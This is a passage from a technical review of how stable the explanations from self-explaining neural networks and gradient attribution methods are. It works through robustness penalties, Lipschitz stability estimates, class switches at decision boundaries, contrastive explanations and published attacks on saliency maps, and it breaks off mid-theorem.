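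The penalty never compares two inputs, so it doesn't ensure that neighbouring inputs get similar weights. Even a penalty of zero allows abrupt changes. With h(x) = x, zero penalty means that θ equals the gradient of f, and hence that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Every differentiable function whose output scales by the same factor as its inputs has this property. A ReLU network without biases (the constants that neurons normally add to their inputs) also has it inside each linear region. Using such a network's gradient as θ gives a model that could be called self-explaining. Its penalty would be zero everywhere except on the boundaries between linear regions, where the gradient does not exist, and its explanation would jump at exactly those boundaries. A relevance network with a continuous output could not reproduce these jumps exactly, but it could approximate them arbitrarily closely.

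When concepts overlap, their weights can also change abruptly without increasing the penalty. Suppose two concepts always have the same value, and their weights are 1 + w(x) and 1 − w(x). The score is twice the concept value for any function w, so w can jump between −50 and 50 from one input to the next without affecting the score or the penalty. Elbaghdadi and colleagues found that learned concepts do overlap, though less completely than in this example.

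The penalty is also weak for inputs close to the origin, because it multiplies the changes in θ by x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola shifted the features of their tabular datasets to have a mean of zero, so an input with the average value of every feature is at the origin, where the penalty is zero however fast θ changes.

### A near-jump with a low average penalty

A small example shows how far the penalty and the Lipschitz constant can diverge. Suppose a university scores applicants roughly by the better of two exam marks, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The model is

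f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with θ = (s, 1 − s) and s = sigmoid((x₁ − x₂)/ε).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the first mark is clearly better, s is close to 1 and the score is close to x₁. If the second is clearly better, the score is close to x₂. The constant ε sets the width of the transition.

Write t = (x₁ − x₂)/ε. The derivative of s is s(1 − s)/ε with respect to x₁ and the negative of that with respect to x₂. Since f = x₂ + s(x₁ − x₂), the derivatives of the score are

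∂f/∂x₁ = s + t·s(1 − s) and ∂f/∂x₂ = (1 − s) − t·s(1 − s).

Subtracting θ leaves t·s(1 − s) in the first position and −t·s(1 − s) in the second, so the penalty is √2·|t|·s(1 − s). It depends only on t, reaches a maximum of about 0.32 at |t| ≈ 1.54, and falls quickly as |t| grows further. When the marks differ by 10ε, it is about 0.0006. The penalty is therefore sizeable only in a strip around the line x₁ = x₂ whose width is a few times ε, and the strip covers fewer applicants as ε shrinks.

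The weights change fastest when one mark rises and the other falls by the same amount. A step of length r in this direction changes x₁ − x₂ by √2·r, which changes s by about √2·r·s(1 − s)/ε. Both weights change by this amount, in opposite directions, so θ moves by about 2r·s(1 − s)/ε. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, the maximum rate of change of θ is 0.5/ε.

For applicants spread evenly over all combinations of marks, the numbers are:

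| ε | Largest penalty | Average penalty | Steepest rate of change of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.019 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.002 | 500 |

With ε = 0.01, an applicant with marks of 0.52 and 0.48 gets weights of 0.98 and 0.02, while an applicant with marks of 0.48 and 0.52 gets weights of 0.02 and 0.98. Both have a score of 0.519, and both sets of weights are within about 0.07 of the true slopes, yet the explanations are nearly opposite. So the explanation can nearly jump even when the average penalty is low.

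The penalty is zero on the line x₁ = x₂, where the weights change fastest. One weight rises as the other falls, and because the two marks are equal, the effects on the score cancel. Training can lower the average penalty in two ways. It can flatten the weights towards constants, as intended, but a model with constant weights cannot reproduce the better of two marks. It can also sharpen the transition, which keeps the predictions accurate but makes the weights less stable. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.001 cuts the average penalty by a factor of about 75 and makes the weights change 100 times as fast.

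Training also evaluates the penalty only at the training examples. With ε = 0.0001 and a thousand evenly spread applicants, about one would have marks that differ by less than 5ε, so the training data would contain almost no sign of the transition.

Trained networks may not behave this way, because a small relevance network may be unable to produce such a steep transition, and ordinary training may not find it. But the possibility comes from measuring slopes at single points, and *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) criticises the self-explaining design on the same ground. A gradient describes the function at one point and cannot be adjusted to the size of neighbourhood a user cares about. The paper plots a wavy one-dimensional function whose tangents at 0.4 and 0.5 differ radically, although one straight line describes the general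 trend well. It proposes a different penalty, which is the error of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs at points sampled around each training example. In the exam example, such a penalty would register the switch from well outside the strip, because a neighbourhood that extends across the line x₁ = x₂ contains a bend that no linear model can fit.

### The stability experiments of 2018

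Since the penalty does not bound L, the evidence for stability has to come from measurements. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated, for a given input x, the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

over all x′ within a small distance of x. For post-hoc methods they replaced θ with the attribution and h(x) with x, which turns the ratio into an ordinary local Lipschitz estimate. In their workshop paper, they set the distance to 0.1 and stressed that no single value of the ratio is ideal, so it serves only for comparing methods.

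For the self-explaining network, they searched for the worst x′ by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves x′ in the direction that raises the ratio fastest. This requires derivatives of the explanation, which software for LIME and SHAP does not provide. For the post-hoc methods, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next point to try. It needs no derivatives, but each trial requires a new explanation. They allowed 200 trials per input for most methods, but 40 for LIME because it is slow. The workshop paper also limited SHAP to 40 trials.

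Small perturbations make little sense for COMPAS, whose features are mostly categories, so each defendant was compared only with similar defendants in the test data. This measure is weaker because it can miss instability between the recorded cases.

The comparison covered five small tabular datasets from the UCI repository (diabetes, heart, yeast, ionosphere and abalone) and the digits of MNIST. On the tabular data the rivals were LIME and SHAP. On MNIST they were LIME, four gradient-based or similar methods, and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that the self-explaining network was consistently and substantially more stable than all of them. Their conference poster lists these estimates for one handwritten 7:

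| Method | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.35 |
| Gradient times input | 1.36 |
| Saliency map | 1.45 |
| Occlusion | 1.66 |
| LIME | 6.23 |

In the workshop paper, too, the methods that only query the model were less stable than the gradient methods. LIME was especially unstable on images, where it assigns one value to a whole patch of pixels.

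Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested the penalty more directly by comparing versions of their network trained with and without it. Without the penalty, slightly perturbed copies of one digit received very different and sometimes contradictory explanations. With λ = 0.0002, the explanations were much more alike. On COMPAS, the penalty made explanations more consistent for two defendants whose records differed only in whether the person was African American. These are selected cases, but they suggest that the penalty makes explanations more stable in practice, even though it doesn't guarantee a bound.

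### The price in accuracy

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola varied λ from 0 to 1 on the breast-cancer dataset and from 0.0001 to 1 on COMPAS, and plotted the estimated ratio against accuracy for each. They describe a natural trade-off between stability and accuracy, but were surprised to find that the penalty often raised accuracy. They attribute this to regularisation, a constraint that can keep a model from fitting noise in the training data.

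The loss of accuracy can be larger, as in the re-implementation *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Plumb and colleagues trained a self-explaining network on a breast-cancer dataset from the same repository and write that the design "seriously impaired its accuracy" compared with a network trained with their own penalty. When they strengthened their penalty until the two networks were about equally accurate, LIME and a similar method gave better explanations of their network than of the self-explaining one. Plumb and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the comparison used one small dataset, so it is not conclusive. Still, the loss of accuracy clearly depends on the task and on how strongly the designer enforces the penalty.

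Nowosadko and colleagues studied the trade-off in their mobile-network simulation by training several networks with different λ and estimating a Lipschitz constant for each. Their results are hard to interpret, partly because the numerator of their printed formula is the change in the model's output, not the change in the relevance scores as in the 2018 ratio. As written, the formula measures the stability of the output. They also report that returns fell as both λ and the estimated constant rose. If that wording is accurate, stability and performance both fell as the penalty grew, so the results don't show a trade-off between them.

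### Is the comparison with post-hoc methods fair?

Because these estimates are lower bounds, a poor search makes a method look more stable than it is. The search for the post-hoc methods can't have been thorough, with 40 or 200 trials in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. Gradient ascent, used for the self-explaining network, is normally much more efficient, so the comparison probably understated the network's relative stability. The unequal searches are therefore unlikely to explain its lead on the tabular datasets, where h(x) = x.

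Gradient ascent is most likely to miss instability when a near-jump is surrounded by flat regions. In the exam example with ε = 0.001, the slope of the weights is below 10⁻⁴⁰ for an applicant whose marks differ by 0.1, which is too small to guide gradient ascent. But the transition is only about 0.07 away, within the search distance of 0.1, and one random guess clearly on the other side would give a ratio of at least 14.

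LIME and SHAP also rely on random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same input. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset. They found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, and nearly deterministic on two of four datasets because it used many samples. The 2018 experiments used 100 samples per explanation for both methods. Random variation can greatly inflate the ratio. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, then two inputs 0.001 apart will have a ratio of about 50, even if the method's average explanation is the same for both. The estimates for LIME and SHAP therefore mix sensitivity to the input with sampling noise. A user who runs LIME once gets both, but only the sensitivity is comparable with what the ratio measures for a self-explaining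 network.

Dividing by the change in h is a problem because it makes the ratio depend on the scale of the concept values. If a network multiplies all its concept values by 10 and divides all its relevance scores by 10, its predictions and robustness penalty stay the same. But the numerator of the ratio becomes 10 times smaller and the denominator 10 times larger, so the network appears 100 times as stable. The gap on MNIST between 0.01 and about 1 is also roughly a factor of 100. The sparsity penalty pushes concept values towards zero, which would tend to have the opposite effect, so it is unclear which side of the comparison the scaling favoured.

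For learned concepts, the ratio's true maximum is probably infinite, because an image can change in hundreds of directions that barely affect the concepts. If the relevance scores respond to any of these changes, the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator and the ratio grows without limit. An estimate of 0.01 only means that θ moved little in the perturbation the researchers examined. The ratio also doesn't measure instability in h. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) reports changing the concepts while θ stayed about the same, and points out that a model with constant θ gets a perfect score of zero.

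The methods also explained different models. On MNIST, the post-hoc methods explained a convolutional network, while the self-explaining network explained its own predictions and was trained with the robustness penalty. In the workshop paper's tabular experiments, LIME and SHAP explained random forests, which average many decision trees and whose scores change in steps. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from the models rather than the explanation methods.

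Plumb and colleagues compared two explanations of the same self-explaining network, one from the network's own weights and one from LIME. They measured stability as the average squared difference between the explanations of an input and its randomly perturbed neighbours. It was 0.0021 for the network's own weights and 0.00075 for LIME, so LIME was more stable. They also measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output at the neighbouring points. The average squared error was 0.000031 for the network's own weights and 0.013 for LIME, roughly 400 times as large. Both results are expected from the derivation above, since the penalty makes the weights match the local slope without forcing the slope to stay the same. LIME fits one linear model to a wider neighbourhood, which evens out local variation but makes the explanation less accurate. The comparison covers only one dataset,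 but it suggests that the large advantage in the 2018 experiments depended heavily on the models and the measure.

### Worst cases, averages and changes in the model

The local Lipschitz estimate remains in use, for example in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for satellite and aerial images. The paper warns that artificial noise can produce images unlike any a sensor would record. The model may be unreliable on those images, so a high ratio might reflect an input that would not occur in practice.

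Several alternatives replace the worst case with some kind of average. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score based on the expected change in the explanation under small random noise, where 1 means no change. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses a score that gives more weight to the features that matter most to a prediction. It compares this weighted score with a worst-case Lipschitz score, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more stable. The two scores agreed for random forests. For gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, the weighted score was between 0.60 and 0.95 and the worst-case score between 0.05 and 0.40, so the same explanations can look fairly stable or very unstable depending on the measure.

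An average is probably the better summary of a typical user's experience. But like the average robustness penalty, it can hide instability that affects only a few inputs. In the exam example, nearly all applicants have stable explanations when ε is small, so the model would score well on average even though explanations for the few applicants with almost equal marks would still reverse after a tiny change. An applicant who contests a decision may well be one of those few.

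All these measures also treat a change in explanation as a fault, even when the model's behaviour has changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a faithful explanation should differ between two inputs if the model handles them differently. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and perturbed some inputs slightly. All the perturbed points kept their predicted class, but the network's internal representations of some were far from those of the original points and resembled those of the other class. The 2018 ratio would count a change in explanation for these points as instability, even though the change might be correct.

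They therefore propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation or in its scores, as well as by the change in the input. They also use percentage changes in the explanation, because attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a measure with a similar aim, which penalises a change in the explanation only when the model's behaviour stays the same. In the exam example, dividing by the change in score would still count the reversal of the weights against the explanation, since the two applicants have identical scores. But the slopes of the score differ between the applicants, and the weights are almost correct as measures of those slopes.

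Agarwal and colleagues restrict all their measures to perturbed inputs with the same predicted class as the original, so they never compare explanations from opposite sides of a decision boundary.

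## What changes when an input crosses the decision boundary

Nowosadko and colleagues write the relevance scores of a self-explaining classifier as a matrix with one row per class, but a user normally sees only the row for the predicted class. When an input crosses the decision boundary, the predicted class changes and the user sees a different row, so the explanation can change abruptly even if every number in the matrix stays the same.

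### A jump with constant weights

Suppose a network has two concepts and two classes, A and B, and uses the weights θ_A = (2, 0.5) and θ_B = (0.5, 2) for every input. The scores are equal when the two concepts have the same value, so the decision boundary is the line h₁ = h₂. Two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of it compare as follows:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts h | (1.01, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.01) |
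| Score of A | 2.520 | 2.505 |
| Score of B | 2.505 | 2.520 |
| Probability of A | 0.504 | 0.496 |
| Predicted class | A | B |
| Displayed weights | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| θ_A − θ_B | (1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |

The concepts change by √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The displayed weights change by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12, which is 150 times as much. If the two inputs were ten times closer together, the ratio would be 1,500. The ratio has no upper limit, because the displayed weights change by 2.12 however short the step across the boundary is. Displaying the products θᵢhᵢ instead doesn't help, because they also change abruptly, from (2.02, 0.50) to (0.50, 2.02).

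The smoothness condition and the robustness penalty do not prevent this. Each class has constant weights, so each satisfies P3 with L = 0, and the penalty is zero for both scores. The model is linear in its concepts, which is the ideal the smoothness assumption is meant to approximate. The linear classifier that received stable explanations in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's workshop paper separated its two classes with a single list of weights, so there was no second list to switch to.

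### Explaining "A rather than B"

The network chooses between A and B by comparing their scores, which differ by (θ_A − θ_B)ᵀh = 1.5h₁ − 1.5h₂. The contrast θ_A − θ_B is the same for both inputs. The concepts contribute 1.515 and −1.5 to the difference for the first input, and 1.5 and −1.515 for the second. A reader can tell from this explanation that the two concepts almost cancel and that a tiny change would reverse the decision.

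This also works when the weights vary. If each class's weights change by at most L times the change in h, the difference between two classes' weights changes by at most 2L times the change in h. So if the weights are smooth, the contrast is too, including across the boundary.

A contrastive explanation explains why a network chose one class, called the fact, rather than another, called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies this to ordinary networks whose last layer is linear. Of the weights in that layer, only the rows for the fact and the foil affect their scores, so the explanation can ignore any part of the network's internal representation that doesn't affect the choice between them.

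However, the order of the classes has to stay fixed. If the software always explains "the predicted class rather than the runner-up", the contrast flips from (1.5, −1.5) to (−1.5, 1.5) at the boundary, a change of 4.24, which is twice the original jump. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) saw the same flip in image heatmaps, where the contrasts for the two most probable classes were each other's inverse. This jump is less harmful than the original one because a reader can get from one contrast to the other by reversing the signs, but can't work out θ_B from θ_A alone.

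Contrasts are also preferable for a reason unrelated to stability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function to every class score changes all the gradients but none of the probabilities. Adding 10h₁ to both scores in the example changes the weights to (12, 0.5) for A and (10.5, 2) for B, but the contrast is still (1.5, −1.5). Judging by the weights, the first concept now seems to dominate both classes, although the classifier's predictions and confidence are unchanged. The classification loss and the robustness penalty are also the same for both versions, so neither steers training toward one of them.

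Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the score gradients of individual classes are "meaningless on their own". This may be a little too strong, since they also found that these gradients became more informative when they trained the scores to reflect how typical an input is of each class. The weights for class A may therefore describe what makes an input resemble A, but they don't explain why A scored higher than B.

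In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten concepts for the class "beagle" from an image classifier and attributed the gap between two class scores to them. One concept that would normally count as evidence for "beagle" favoured "English foxhound" when the two breeds were compared. Several important concepts raised both scores, presumably because they were features of hounds in general, so their effects on the gap partly cancelled. Effects cancelled less between "beagle" and "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the model confuses less often. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the highest-ranked concepts changed the gap more than removing random ones. Visser and colleagues advise relying on the signs and ranking rather than the exact values, because the extracted concepts reproduce the network's internal representation imperfectly.

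With more than two classes, someone has to choose which class to contrast with the prediction, and the runner-up is not always a good choice. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, discuss a picture of several instruments that a network labelled "cello" with a probability of 0.839. The runner-up was "acoustic guitar" at 0.081, but that label referred to a different object in the picture. The competing label for the same object was "violin", in fourth place at 0.021. Their method first groups labels that often appear together among a classifier's top predictions. It then contrasts the groups with each other, and finally the classes within each group. For "cello" against "violin", it highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body, which makes sense because cellos have larger bodies.

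### Steep outputs and changing explanations

One objection to the smoothness assumption is that some reasonable functions, such as a sigmoid, give very different outputs for inputs that are close together, so there is no obvious reason the explanations for those inputs should be similar.

A steep output doesn't require a changing explanation. Take a classifier with one feature and p = sigmoid(100x). The probability rises from 0.007 at x = −0.05 to 0.993 at x = 0.05, but the score is 100x throughout, so the weight on x stays at 100. The smoothness assumption limits how fast the weights change, not how large they are. In the example with classes A and B, the probability hardly moves but the displayed explanation reverses.

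The objection has more force if the explanation describes the probability instead of the score. For p = sigmoid(wᵀx), the chain rule gives

∇p = p(1 − p)w.

This gradient always points in the direction of w, so the features keep their signs and relative importance everywhere, but its length changes. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and approaches zero as the model becomes more confident. With w = 100, the gradient is 25 at the boundary and about 0.66 at x = 0.05, a 38-fold drop over a very short distance. The Lipschitz constant of ∇p is about 0.096‖w‖², so doubling the steepness of the classifier makes its probability gradient four times as unstable. Anyone who only needs to know which features matter most can avoid these changes in length by rescaling the gradient to a fixed length.

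The objection is also correct when the score itself has a steep S shape, for example because the model predicts a quantity that rises abruptly at some threshold. The slope then goes from small to large and back to small within a short distance, and weights that match it have to change just as fast. This can happen without a change of class.

### Scores or probabilities

For two classes, softmax gives A the probability sigmoid(f_A − f_B). The network in the example therefore gives the same probabilities as a network with a single score, 1.5h₁ − 1.5h₂, followed by a sigmoid. The two-score network's explanation jumps by 2.12 at the boundary, while the single-score network's explanation is always (1.5, −1.5). So the jump depends partly on whether the programmer gave the output layer one score or two. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves a related equivalence for training. Under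 gradient descent, the difference between the two classes' weights in a linear softmax model plays the same role as the weights of a sigmoid model.

For any number of classes, the gradient of the probability of class t is

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)(∇f_t − Σ α_s∇f_s),

where the sum runs over the other classes and α_s is class s's share of the probability that t does not receive. Explaining a probability is thus already a contrastive explanation, in which each alternative counts according to how plausible the model finds it. Wang and Wang call it the weighted contrast. It has an advantage over contrasting with the runner-up alone, because the weights α_s change gradually when two alternatives swap places. It does still flip at the boundary if the display always shows the predicted class. With two classes, ∇p_B = −∇p_A, so the gradient reverses exactly where it is longest. In the example it goes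 from (0.375, −0.375) to (−0.375, 0.375).

Wang and Wang illustrate the practical difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross, which a network labelled "northern fulmar" with a probability of 0.731, against 0.221 for the correct species. They used GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from the activations of a late convolutional layer and the gradients of a class score. Blurring the areas marked as evidence against "albatross" should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. When they computed the map from the probability instead of the score, blurring the negative areas raised the albatross probability to 0.835.

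Eriksson and colleagues repeated these experiments with their own code and found mostly the same numerical patterns, although they also found errors in the original equations and could not make their heatmaps look like the published ones. On bird photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, that class averaged 28.8% of the top two classes' combined probability. They then kept only the areas that each method marked as counting against that class and blurred the rest, which should have lowered its share. The share rose to 40.2% with GradCAM on the scores but fell to 19.9% with the weighted contrast.

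Explaining probabilities isn't always the better choice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that explaining scores helps attributions locate the relevant part of an image, while GradCAM and similar methods do better with probabilities. The difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. The gradients of probabilities also almost vanish for confident predictions, so a user could mistake a decisive concept for an unimportant one. Leaving the choice unstated seems clearly wrong. According to Wang and Wang, this happens often, because classifiers in the PyTorch library usually end before the softmax step, and popular tools therefore apply methods designed for probabilities to scores.

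### Stability measures that leave out crossings

Researchers who measure stability often exclude the class switch by definition. The relative input stability of Agarwal and colleagues is the largest value of

‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

over inputs x′ near x that have the same predicted class as x. Here e(x) is the explanation, the divisions inside the norms are element by element, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

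In the example, if we treat the concepts as the input, every neighbour of the first input with the same predicted class has the same displayed weights. The first input's relative input stability is therefore 0, the best possible value. If the measure allowed x′ to be the second input, the value would be at least 220.

Agarwal and colleagues also add the same-class condition when they restate the 2018 local Lipschitz estimate, although the original formula doesn't include it. The accompanying text in the workshop paper covers only changes too subtle to alter the prediction much. For self-explaining networks, the formula compares θ(x) with θ(x′) but doesn't specify whether θ is the whole matrix or the row of the predicted class. The example gets a perfect score of 0 if θ is the whole matrix, but the estimate is unbounded near the boundary if θ is only the predicted class's row.

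Some newer work is stricter about which perturbed inputs it accepts. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which tests explanations for systems that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, accepts a perturbed input only if it keeps the same predicted class and a similar confidence. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates explanations of a model's uncertainty rather than its prediction, and replaces the same-class condition with a requirement that the two inputs' uncertainties differ by less than 0.05. With two classes, explaining uncertainty avoids the switch because the probabilities of A and B always have the same variance.

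Excluding crossings affects the results only for borderline inputs, but for those it leaves out the largest instability a user could encounter. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a perturbation can change the predicted class only if the gap between the two highest scores is at most √2 times the length of the change in the scores. The scores in the example have a Lipschitz constant of 2.5, so a step of at most 0.1 can close a gap of at most 0.35. If an input's predicted class has a probability above 0.59, no such step can change that class, so excluding crossings does not change the input's result.

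### Should a new decision get a new explanation?

There is a reasonable case for the same-class condition, because explanations of "approved" and "rejected" answer different questions and it would be odd to demand that they match. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) formalizes a version of this idea. If an explainer justifies the label "savannah" by the presence of a zebra, other pictures with a zebra should get that label too. An explanation that stayed the same across the boundary would justify two opposite decisions and fail this test. The contrast (1.5, −1.5) also fails if the display omits the concept values, which determine whether the model predicts A or B.

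A display of the predicted class's weights that didn't jump would also be uninformative, because the size of the jump is ‖θ_A − θ_B‖, which is zero only if both classes have the same weights at the boundary. Xie and colleagues give a real example close to this. A network labelled one picture of a screwdriver "screwdriver" (0.49, against 0.38 for "syringe") and another "syringe" (0.50, against 0.38 for "screwdriver"). The separate heatmaps for the two classes were almost identical, so a user could not have told them apart without labels. The contrastive maps highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

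The argument for a new explanation is weaker when the model behaves in almost the same way on both sides of the boundary. The network in the example applies the same matrix of weights to both inputs, and each score moves by only 0.015. The explanation changes because the display shows only the weights for the predicted class. Someone whose case falls just on A's side sees weights of 2 and 0.5 and will probably conclude that the first concept matters four times as much as the second, while someone with an almost identical case on B's side will probably conclude the reverse. Neither sees the other's explanation or learns that the two concepts have equal and opposite weights in the choice between A and B.

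For borderline cases, it seems better to display the weights of both classes, or their contrast in a fixed order, together with the concept values and the gap between the scores. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a similar, broader recommendation that decision-support systems provide evidence for and against each option instead of defending a single recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested such a system in two experiments with human participants. Those who used it made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They also relied less on the model when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right.

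## How bends in the decision boundary change gradient explanations

A gradient explanation can also change abruptly between two inputs with the same predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) illustrate this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* with a drawing of a classifier that has two input features. Its decision boundary consists of straight segments that meet at corners, which is roughly the shape they expect in large networks. The gradient is horizontal alongside one segment and vertical alongside the next. Near the corner, a small step can therefore switch the explanation from one feature to the other without crossing the boundary.

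### Surfaces of equal score

All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map. Moving along this surface leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient therefore points the same way everywhere on a flat surface and changes direction where the surface bends.

Suppose a university scores applicants by the better of two exam marks, max(x₁, x₂), and admits everyone with a score above 0.5. Lines of equal score, including the decision boundary, are L-shaped, with the corner where the two marks are equal. An applicant with marks of 0.52 and 0.51 gets a gradient of (1, 0), while one with marks of 0.51 and 0.52 gets (0, 1). Both are admitted with a score of 0.52, but the first explanation gives all the influence to the first exam and the second gives it all to the second exam.

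The decision boundary here is the surface where the score is 0.5, but the gradient at an input depends on the equal-score surface through that input. The corner in that surface causes the jump, and the distance to the decision boundary has little to do with it. Swapping marks of 0.92 and 0.91 also reverses the explanation, although the nearest rejected applicant is almost 0.6 away. An applicant with marks of 0.51 and 0.10 is only 0.01 from the boundary, but no step shorter than 0.29 changes the gradient.

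### Attacks on explanations

Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if someone can find an image that looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different explanation. They tested three explanation methods on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They rescaled each explanation's values to add up to 1, so only changes in the relative importance of pixels counted.

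They compared the maps before and after each perturbation by measuring the rank correlation between the two orderings of all the pixels, and the overlap between the two sets of 1,000 most important pixels, out of roughly 50,000 in the image. No pixel value could change by more than a fixed amount, at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 was enough to reduce the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after the change to less than 30% for all three methods. Deliberate attacks lowered both measures much further without changing the label or significantly affecting the model's confidence. One attack reduced the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In a third type of attack, Ghorbani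 and colleagues chose a region for the map to highlight, and moved the explanation for a picture of a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

The 30% figure probably overstates how bad the effect of random noise would look to a user. The noise reshuffled individual pixels but left the general shape of the maps largely intact, whereas the centre-of-mass attack changed what a viewer would notice. Displacement of the centre of mass also matched visible changes better than either of the two main measures did.

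Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. Given a target map hᵗ, they searched for an image x′ near the original x that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets how much a change in the output counts. In this way they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out a sentence announcing that it had been manipulated.

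The main test used VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and three that pass relevance or modified gradients backwards through the layers. The manipulated explanations closely resembled the targets for all six methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 10⁻³. The attack worked about as well on three other architectures.

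In the linear regions of a ReLU network, the explanation has no slope for a search to follow. Both teams therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, during the search, and then tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network.

Like the bull mastiff photograph, these are worst cases, so they don't show how often a user would encounter one by accident. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps to a change in the network's sensitivity, which the gradient measures correctly at both inputs.

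### What the Hessian explains

For a small step δ, the change in the gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has a Hessian of zero and a constant gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues then consider the simplest model whose gradient can change, S(x) = g(wᵀx), which is a weighted sum followed by a curved function g. Its gradient is g′(wᵀx)w, and a step δ changes each component of it by a relative amount of

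wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx).

An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε maximizes wᵀδ by moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. wᵀδ then equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its d weights all have the same absolute value, that sum is √d. This is about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change per pixel would have about seven times the effect on the larger image. In experiments, the explanations of CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to disturb than those of ImageNet images.

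However, this model can't account for the changes they measured. Every input with the same wᵀx has the same score, so the surfaces of equal score are flat and only the length of the gradient changes, as with the probability gradient of a sigmoid classifier. The rescaling they applied to their maps would remove that change.

A more recent result has the same limitation. For the same one-layer model, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) proves that the gradient changes between x and x′ by at most sup|g″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖, where sup|g″| is the largest second derivative of g. If g is a sigmoid, this gives a constant of 0.096‖w‖².

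The gradient's direction can change only if the network combines neurons with different weights. In the one-layer model, the step that disturbs the explanation most is also the step that changes the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues also found a sign of changing gradient direction in a deeper network. They measured the angle between these two steps for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the steps can be nearly perpendicular. When they are, the step that disturbs the explanation most runs along the surface of equal score, so it can turn the gradient while barely affecting the prediction.

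### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues isolate the gradient's direction by dividing the gradient by its length. This gives the unit vector n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖, where g is the output for the predicted class. The vector is perpendicular to the surface where g is constant, and how quickly it turns depends only on how sharply that surface bends.

Curvature measures this. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so walking a distance s along it turns the perpendicular direction by s/r radians. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and the extreme values at each point are among its principal curvatures. Let λ_max be the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the relevant piece of the surface. Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues says that for two inputs p and p₀ on the same surface,

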